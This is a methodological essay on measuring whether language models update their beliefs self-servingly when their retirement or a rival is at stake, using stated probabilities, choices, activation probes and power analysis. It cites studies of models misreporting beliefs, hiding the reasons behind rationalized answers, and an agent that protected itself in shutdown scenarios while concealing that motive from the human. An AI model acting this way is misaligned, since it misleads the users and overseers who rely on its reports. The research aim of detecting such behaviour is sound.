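In a version for language models, researchers could ask a model whether it or another system will score higher on a test. After the model gives its starting probability, they would tell it either that the company will retire the lower scorer or that the test is a rehearsal and the company will discard the results. In both conditions, they would then show the model the same laboratory report with the same stated accuracy.

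The message about retirement might also make the model read more carefully, or take the test more seriously. Running both versions with two unconnected systems would measure that effect:

effect of the model's stake = (gap with retirement − gap with rehearsal, own system) − (gap with retirement − gap with rehearsal, unconnected systems)

If retirement raises the gap by 0.25 when the model is one of the systems and by 0.10 when it is not, the remaining 0.15 is specific to the model's own involvement. The prompt should also state how important the test is. Participants who received more bad signals later rated IQ tests as less important and reported less effort, and a model that could reinterpret the stakes might do the same. A null result would be less informative than a positive one, because a motive to look better than the rival would apply even in a rehearsal.

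## Is the distortion in what the model says or in what it believes?

A language model that seems to update in its own favour may hold a flattering belief, or it may hold an accurate belief and report something else. Stated probabilities alone can't separate these cases. A researcher can also infer a probability from the model's choices, or estimate one from its internal activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. A self-serving bias that appears only in the stated probabilities suggests that the model misreports its belief, while a bias that appears in all three measures suggests that the belief itself is distorted. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a probe to compare a model's updates after good and bad news about itself.

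### How each measure works

Training may also teach a model to state probabilities that differ from the ones guiding its decisions. Asking the model whether it is biased doesn't establish whether its statements or its beliefs are distorted. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to have random preferences, then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute of an option. The answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind the models' choices, but the models may have recalled a learned fact about themselves rather than observed how they decide.

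We can infer a probability from a model's choices if we know how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a customer should pick the model over a rival only if the model's chance of being better is above some threshold. If the model recommends itself at a threshold of 60% but not at 70%, its implied probability is between the two. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used nine thresholds and compared the point where each model's choice switched with the probability it stated. Choices can also contain errors. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

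A preference can also distort choices. If wanting to be chosen adds 0.5 to the log odds behind a model's recommendations, a belief of 60% will look like 71%. This matters less for measuring updating, because the 0.5 is present both before and after a report and cancels when the researcher subtracts the earlier log odds from the later. It would not cancel if the report changed the strength of the preference.

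Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word or word piece. They avoid rounding, but they describe the model's next output, which depends on more than its belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best action a probability above 90% when that action was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a model stated for its own choices differed from its token probabilities when it made those choices.

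To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records the activations in one layer and trains a classifier to predict a label from them. The model doesn't change. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, because the developers don't release the activations.

A probe that uses the model's own statements as labels learns to predict those statements, including any distortion in them, so its agreement with the model's reports is not evidence of what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B answered unreliably about its own objectives, and warned that lie-detection probes built on such answers may be unreliable too.

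Training a probe on the correct answers can hide a distortion in what the model believes. Suppose the activations represent a 75% chance that the model is better when the evidence supports only 60%. A probe trained on the correct answers to questions about the model can learn to turn that 75% into 60%. The researcher should therefore train the probe on neutral questions and apply it to questions about the model. This assumes that the model represents both kinds of question in the same way, which the researcher can partly check by testing the probe on neutral topics left out of its training.

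Different probes can also give conflicting results. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined models trained to accept false facts. After some types of training, an ordinary probe classified the models' representations of the false facts as true, but a probe designed to find any remaining difference could still distinguish most of them from those of true facts.

### Internal and verbal updates in strategic games

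*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compared probes with verbal answers in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. In one game, the model repeatedly played an opponent of unknown type. The prompt gave the probability that each type would choose action A, for example 28% for one type and 63% for the other. Each A is then 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 times as probable from the second type, which determines the Bayesian update. The researchers then calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (a correlation) and the slope (γ).

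Across 800 games, the internal updates were much more Bayesian than the verbal ones in early rounds, and Llama's internal slope began close to 1. Both kinds of update then became less Bayesian. The internal correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10. In poker and in The Chameleon, a word game about finding an impostor, this happened by the third turn. Llama's later internal updates mostly went in the right direction but were too small.

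The probes also estimated hidden facts more accurately than the verbal answers in four of five tests. To check that the probes weren't doing the inference themselves, the researchers trained a similar linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt. That predictor identified the opponent's type at close to chance, while the probe on Llama's activations did well above chance. This is good evidence that the model had inferred something about the opponent that its answers didn't fully reflect.

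The probes still had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers trained them on games with known answers. That training pushes the probes' probabilities towards the right size, and the verbal answers had no such help. Part of the early slope of 1 may therefore come from the probe's training. The researchers also calculated the "verbal" belief about the opponent's type from the token probabilities of the possible answers, not from a stated percentage, so the study can't show whether asking for a number would have produced the same gap.

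The information in the activations affected play only modestly. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different opponent strategy, the models' actions shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In about 95% of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. So even if a probe's reading is even-handed, the model may not act even-handedly.

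GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be tested only verbally. Like the open-weight models, they became less Bayesian in their updating over long games, but more slowly.

### Stated beliefs and actions in biochemical searches

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* compared beliefs with actions in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each search, a model proposed ten batches of experiments, for example to find the best ingredients for a reaction, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. The researchers measured its beliefs in two ways:

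- **From its reasoning.** Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the written reasoning and estimated how probable the model considered each ingredient to be part of the best combination.
- **From its actions.** The researchers counted how often each ingredient appeared in the batch and mixed this share with an equal probability for every ingredient.

Suppose there are four possible ingredients and three of the five experiments in a batch use the same one. Under the formula, the action belief for that ingredient is 44%, the weighted average of the equal probability of 25% (weight 4/9) and the observed share of 60% (weight 5/9).

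The two measures had a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 pieces of reasoning, and both showed the overreaction described earlier. They aren't fully independent, because the reasoning often mentioned the experiments the model went on to choose. But GPT-5-mini wasn't just copying those choices, since in 35% of batches an ingredient it gave the highest probability didn't appear.

Two measures can be highly correlated and still have different scales. In the protein searches, which had 20 amino acids to choose from and ten experiments per batch, a model that used the same amino acid every time would have an action belief of only 37%. Models also chose some ingredients to learn about them, not because they seemed best. The study is therefore better evidence that stated and action beliefs move together than that they move by the same amount.

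Noise can make either measure show a false overreaction, just as it can make δ look too low in a regression. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the slope of the agent's updates against its earlier beliefs should have been zero, but the usual calculation gave −0.035. Using the reading from one step earlier, much as Barron used instrumental variables, brought the slope back to almost zero. Probe readings need a similar correction, since different amounts of noise could make two measures of the same belief differ.

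In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities contain all the information that their choices reveal. Models estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, either made a diagnosis or declined to. The researchers then used the stated probability to predict whether the patient had the condition, with and without the model's decision as an additional input. If adding the decision improves the prediction, the model has used information that its stated probability left out.

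A statistical test found that the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. On average, adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama-4 Scout. A researcher could run the same test on questions about a model and its rival. If the model's recommendations helped predict which system was really better, after accounting for its stated probabilities, those probabilities would be leaving out information the model had.

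### Locating a self-serving gap

For each measure, the researcher first estimates γ_fav − γ_unf, then subtracts the corresponding difference in matching neutral trials. In this table, "gap" means the difference that remains.

| Stated probability | Choices | Probe | Likeliest source | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No gap | No gap | Reporting | Choices and probe too noisy to reveal the gap |
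| Gap | Gap | Gap | Belief | A probe trained on the model's own statements |
| Gap | Gap | No gap | Advocacy that affects both answers and choices | A probe reading information the model doesn't use |
| No gap | Gap | Gap | Belief, hidden by modest reports | Rounding in the stated numbers |
| No gap | Gap | No gap | A preference that changes with the news | Errors in turning beliefs into choices |
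| No gap | No gap | Gap | An internal lean that the model corrects before answering | A probe that doesn't carry over from neutral questions |

The three gaps are comparable only after adjusting for how strongly each measure responds in general. In the earlier worked example, the model's stated probabilities have a γ of 0.70 without a stake, 0.80 for good news and 0.55 for bad news. If a probe registers only half of every update, its values will be 0.35, 0.40 and 0.275. Dividing the gap between good and bad news by the neutral γ gives 0.36 for both measures, so the distortion is equally large in the activations. Without this adjustment, the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.125, which would wrongly suggest that half of it comes from reporting.

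*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a reading taken after a question may show what the model favours now, not a belief it held beforehand. The researcher should take the probe reading after the model has seen the report but before it begins to answer, and compare it with answers given without further reasoning. Otherwise the belief may have changed between the two measurements.

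### Replacing payment for honest reports

Economists often pay people according to a scoring rule that gives them the highest expected score when they report what they believe. With a quadratic rule, the score is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.79 by reporting 70% and only 0.75 by reporting 90%. This works if the person wants a higher payment and has no larger stake in the outcome. Barron had to correct for people who used their reports as insurance.

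Yamin and colleagues argue that researchers have little basis for assuming what a model values, and that it is hard to make a promised reward credible to a model. Points mentioned in a prompt may matter to the model only as part of its instructions. If the prompt also threatens to replace the model, a small loss of points may not outweigh the benefit of a flattering report.

Telling a model how it will be scored can still act as an instruction. When Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would determine their score, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt, while Llama-4 Scout's changed more. The small effect on GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 could mean that their reports were already sincere, or that the rule gave them no reason to change their answers.

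Training can make the reward work even if the model doesn't want it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Sun and colleagues rewarded models for stating probabilities close to the correct ones, which made the stated probabilities more accurate but didn't always improve decisions. A researcher could apply the same training to neutral questions and check whether a self-serving gap in the model's reports about itself disappears. But the result would apply to the retrained model, whose beliefs may have changed along with its reports.

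Choices that affect someone else are a better replacement. The researcher can ask the model to advise a customer at several thresholds and in several settings, then check whether a single probability is consistent with all the advice. The model has to try to serve the customer, but it doesn't have to value points. The neutral trials show how well it serves the customer.

### Does "belief" mean anything beyond the outputs?

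One objection is that a language model only produces text, so there is no fact about what it believes beyond what it says. Atwell and colleagues avoid the question by treating stated probabilities as behavioural commitments. This is enough to show that a model's reports are biased, and biased reports can mislead users whatever their cause. But if nothing beyond the reports counts as belief, it makes no sense to ask whether they are sincere.

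The distinction between belief and report can still be useful if it predicts what a model will do in a new setting. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases each from kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred a single number from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others.

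These predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and were less accurate for weaker ones. The method also worked for types of decision and subject areas that weren't used to fit it. Allowing each model two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement, as one would expect if its reports and decisions drew on the same belief.

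Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the inferred belief, especially in capable models. That supports using stated probabilities on neutral topics, but doesn't show that they remain good measures when the model has a stake in the answer. The same method could test this. Suppose a model says it has an 80% chance of beating a rival. If it believes this, it should also accept bets and recommend itself when the required chance of winning is anything up to about 80%. If it stops at 65%, its stated probability doesn't predict its choices.

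### The nearest evidence on models with a stake

Several studies come close to the missing experiment. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that didn't mention the hint. A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted this behaviour about as well as another language model that had read all the reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better. Probes can therefore detect some motivated reasoning that isn't apparent from the text, but the models had no stake in the hinted answer.

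*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared a model's stated judgements about other people's motives with its internal judgements, as read by a probe. Adding a sentence that made two doctors rivals for a job raised the model's rating of one doctor's self-interest by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. The probe estimate is imprecise, but the top of its 95% interval, 0.32, is still below 0.50. So evidence can change a model's answer much more than it changes the probe's reading.

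When models do have a stake, their replies may leave out their reasons. In the shutdown and replacement scenarios that Zhang and colleagues created for *SurvAIval*, one agent protected itself in 79 episodes. Its private reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of them, but it told the human so in only 17 of those. This gap is between the agent's written reasoning and its replies about its motives, and the researchers didn't measure probabilities or use a probe.

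Data from the strategic-games study might allow a first test. A low card in an opponent's hand is good news for a model playing poker. The researchers recorded the model's internal and verbal beliefs about the card as play continued, but didn't compare its responses to good and bad news. A new analysis could estimate γ for both kinds of belief, separately for bets that suggest a low card and bets that suggest a high one. Showing the same hands to a model that is only watching the game would provide the neutral baseline.

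## How many trials and prompt wordings are needed?

Under plausible assumptions, about 40 prompt wordings, each with 20 matched pairs of answers, are enough to detect a gap of 0.11 between γ_fav and γ_unf. Subtracting a separately measured baseline roughly doubles the number of wordings needed. Even thousands of answers to a single wording can be misleading, because the asymmetry may change with the wording.

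A matched pair is two answers to prompts that differ only in which system the report favours. Each pair gives one estimate of the gap, which is the size of one update divided by the log likelihood ratio, minus the same quantity for the other update.

### Why one wording isn't enough

Suppose a model's self-serving asymmetry averages zero across prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A researcher picks a wording for which the asymmetry is 0.20 and collects 5,000 pairs. If the estimates from individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.22. This interval is accurate for the chosen wording but excludes the model's average of zero.

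Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, found large differences of this kind. They took multiple-choice questions in African languages that seven open-weight models had answered correctly, then suggested a wrong answer. Models chose that answer more often when the suggestion called it correct than when it called it merely possible, by 42.5 percentage points with one style of wording, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. The 95% interval for the average increase was 28.4 to 32.3 points when it allowed only for the choice of questions, but 20.7 to 42.0 when it also allowed for the choice of wordings. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, since three wordings give little information about how much wordings vary. A standard t-interval calculated from the three increases would run from about 2 to 58 points.

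Psychologists have known about this problem since Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about language in general from an analysis that treats the words in an experiment as the only ones that matter. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly separate an AI system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across all similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced their work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. A claim that a model updates in its own favour is about prompts in general, so wordings are the units to sample.

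### The power calculation

The standard error of the average gap is:

standard error = √((τ² + σ²/n)/T)

T is the number of wordings and n is the number of matched pairs per wording. τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across wordings, and σ is the standard deviation of single-pair estimates within a wording.

With τ = 0.20, σ = 0.60, n = 20 and T = 40, the standard error is √((0.04 + 0.018)/40) = 0.038. A true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level, so the smallest detectable gap is 0.107. (By the same rule, Barron's experiment on people could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.20 to 0.25.)

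| Wordings | Pairs per wording | Total pairs | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 0.187 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.107 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 0.098 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 0.075 |

Doubling the number of pairs per wording lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 0.107 to 0.098, while doubling the number of wordings lowers it to 0.075. Extra pairs reduce only the σ²/n term, so a study with 40 wordings could not reliably detect a gap below 0.089 even with unlimited pairs.

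In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) saw the same pattern in real data. They asked models playing shoppers whether they would buy a product mentioned in a customer's message, and they paraphrased that message. For nearly every model, they detected differences between products more often with 20 paraphrases and 5 answers to each than with 5 paraphrases and 20 answers to each.

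The wordings have to be independent. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions about self-interest and had a model paraphrase each in six ways, but counted the 180 paraphrases as 30 units because paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers. Forty prompts made from eight basic scenarios may likewise provide little more information than eight independent prompts.

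### How much do wordings matter?

No published study seems to have measured τ for self-serving updating, and results from other tasks vary widely. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted a model's classifications by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping synonyms shifted them by about 3. An estimate of τ from wordings that differ only in synonyms could therefore be much too low.

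In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), changes that preserved a question's meaning accounted for roughly half of the variation in correctness in most open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the drop in accuracy came from typos and odd formatting. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 4.5's average accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so their figures also include random variation between answers.

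That random variation can be large. *BiAxisBias* (2026) reports that a model's choice changed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings, and in 6.3% of cases when the same wording was repeated three times. Repeated runs can also differ greatly in tests that use many wordings. The Two-role Benchmark has 23 to 55 phrasings for each part of the prompt, yet one model's rate had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs (*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*).

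Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found much smaller effects. Wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance in average scores on a safety benchmark and 2.7% on a multiple-choice test. The 2.7% excludes a prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring, because the sensitivity shrank when a language model judged the answers. Researchers should therefore check for unreadable answers before estimating τ.

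Most of these studies measured how much a score changes with wording, but τ describes how much the difference between two scores changes. A wording that raises both updates in a matched pair by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged, so τ could be small even in a model that is sensitive to wording. The *AfriSyCo* results show that we can't safely assume τ is small.

### Estimating τ and σ in a pilot

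A small pilot can supply both values. Suppose a researcher tries 15 wordings with 20 pairs each. The standard deviation of the pairs within a wording, pooled across wordings, is σ. The standard deviation of the 15 averages, s, includes random error as well as real differences between wordings, so the researcher subtracts the error:

τ² = s² − σ²/n

If σ is 0.60 and s is 0.24, τ² is 0.0576 − 0.018 = 0.0396, so τ is about 0.20. Without the subtraction, random variation between answers would count as an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one answer per prompt make this mistake.

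Fifteen wordings give only a rough estimate of τ. If gaps follow a bell curve, the 95% range for τ in this example is roughly 0.11 to 0.35. At 0.35, the main experiment could detect only gaps of about 0.17 or more, so planning for a value above the estimate is safer.

The pilot should not choose wordings by their results. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) kept a variant of a question only if at least one of seven models had failed it. That works for finding weaknesses, but keeping only the wordings that produce an asymmetry would exaggerate the average asymmetry. Kaplan's preliminary run suggested that training on harmful advice had made a model about 18 points less likely to give the aligned answer on questions about self-interest, but the drop was 12 points with new questions.

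Repeated answers also need a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At zero, the model nearly always takes the most probable word, so asking the same question 20 times yields little more information than asking once. Messing points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that some variation persists even at zero, for example because providers process requests in batches. It recommends several trials per question, a power analysis and error bars on every result. The guidance doesn't cover tests of how models tend to behave, but the same statistics apply to them.

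### Pairing and clustering

Comparing matched pairs of prompts removes the variation they share. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models need to differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Comparing them question by question and averaging several answers to each reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

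The analysis must also treat pairs with the same wording as a group. In the worked example, treating all 800 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.038. A model with no average asymmetry would then seem to have one in about 25% of experiments instead of 5%. This false-positive rate would rise with more pairs per wording, reaching about 67% at 200 pairs per wording.

Messing found that intervals became less reliable as the number of comparisons between chatbots' answers grew. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. Helm and Priebe split 50 messages about the same pair of trainers into two groups, so there was no real difference between the groups. Standard paired tests still showed a difference more than 80% of the time in some set-ups.

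The simplest valid analysis averages the gap within each wording and runs a t-test on the averages. Helm and Priebe's alternative flips the sign of each wording's average at random, recalculates the overall average and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of recalculated averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five wordings allow only 32 combinations of signs, so an exact version of the test can't produce a p-value below 6.25%, and reaching the 5% level takes at least six wordings.

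A regression can handle wordings with unequal numbers of trials and trials with different priors. Clustered standard errors, which Evan Miller applied to model evaluations in 2024, account for correlated errors among answers from the same group. A multilevel model estimates that correlation separately. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors still work when the correlation differs between groups, while a simple multilevel model assumes it is the same in every group. For self-serving updating, the multilevel model must let the gap between γ_fav and γ_unf vary by wording, because letting only the average answer vary would leave out τ.

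### Error in the baseline

The neutral baseline is also an estimate. Its error carries over into the difference:

standard error of the difference = √(standard error with a stake² + standard error without a stake²)

If the two errors are equal and independent, their combined error is √2 times as large as either. In the worked example, the error rises from 0.038 to 0.054, and the smallest detectable gap rises from 0.107 to 0.151. Bringing the smallest detectable gap back down to 0.107 takes 80 wordings in each condition.

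Suppose the gap is 0.14 with a stake and 0.05 without one. If the researcher treats the baseline as exact, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.16, which looks like evidence of self-interest. Including the baseline's uncertainty gives the correct interval, −0.02 to 0.20, which contains zero. A design that compares four gaps, such as retirement and rehearsal for the model's own system and for an unconnected one, has twice the standard error of a single gap.

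Using the same wordings in both conditions can recover much of this loss. If a wording widens the gap both with and without a stake, the shared part of that effect cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. If the true gaps in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.75, a test with 40 shared wordings could detect a difference of about 0.105. But adding wordings can't remove the uncertainty about whether a baseline from one topic applies to another.

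### Showing that an asymmetry is small

A non-significant result doesn't establish that a model is even-handed, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that a meaningful gap exists, rather than that there is none. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 0.10, and runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the gap is below 0.10 and one for whether it is above −0.10. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

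Suppose two experiments each estimate a gap of 0.02. With a standard error of 0.038, the 90% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, which supports the claim that any asymmetry is smaller than 0.10. With a standard error of 0.12, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.22. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but the second experiment hasn't ruled out a substantial bias. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.10 requires about 50 wordings, or 100 in each condition with an independent baseline.

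Researchers need to justify the margin they choose. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. If a model starts at 50% and has an average γ of 0.70, a gap of 0.10 means that it gives itself a 73.9% chance of being better after a favourable report with a likelihood ratio of 4. After an equally strong unfavourable report, it gives the rival a 71.1% chance. A researcher could argue that this difference of about three points is too small to matter. Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. It had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even trivial effects would be statistically significant.

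A gap can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles and found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, inside the margin of 10 points.

A finding of equivalence applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan trained one version of a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice. With reasoning on, their answers about self-interest differed by no more than about 3 points, but with reasoning off, the first version gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. Researchers who report no asymmetry larger than 0.10 should therefore specify the reasoning setting.

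### Many models and many outcomes

Testing 20 unbiased models at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. Correction reduces statistical power. At Holm's strictest threshold for 20 models, the smallest detectable gap in the worked example rises from 0.107 to about 0.147.

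If all the models see the same wordings, an unlucky choice of wordings can skew the results for several models at once. Similar results from five models are then weaker confirmation than they seem, and testing a new set of wordings would be a better check than adding a sixth model.

Preregistration, which the International Network calls best practice, means fixing the research plan before collecting the data. For this experiment, the plan should specify how to choose the wordings, how many pairs to collect, which answers to exclude and whether to compare gaps as differences or ratios. It should also name the main outcome and the equivalence margin. Otherwise a researcher could try several wordings, reasoning settings and baselines, then report the combination with the largest gap.
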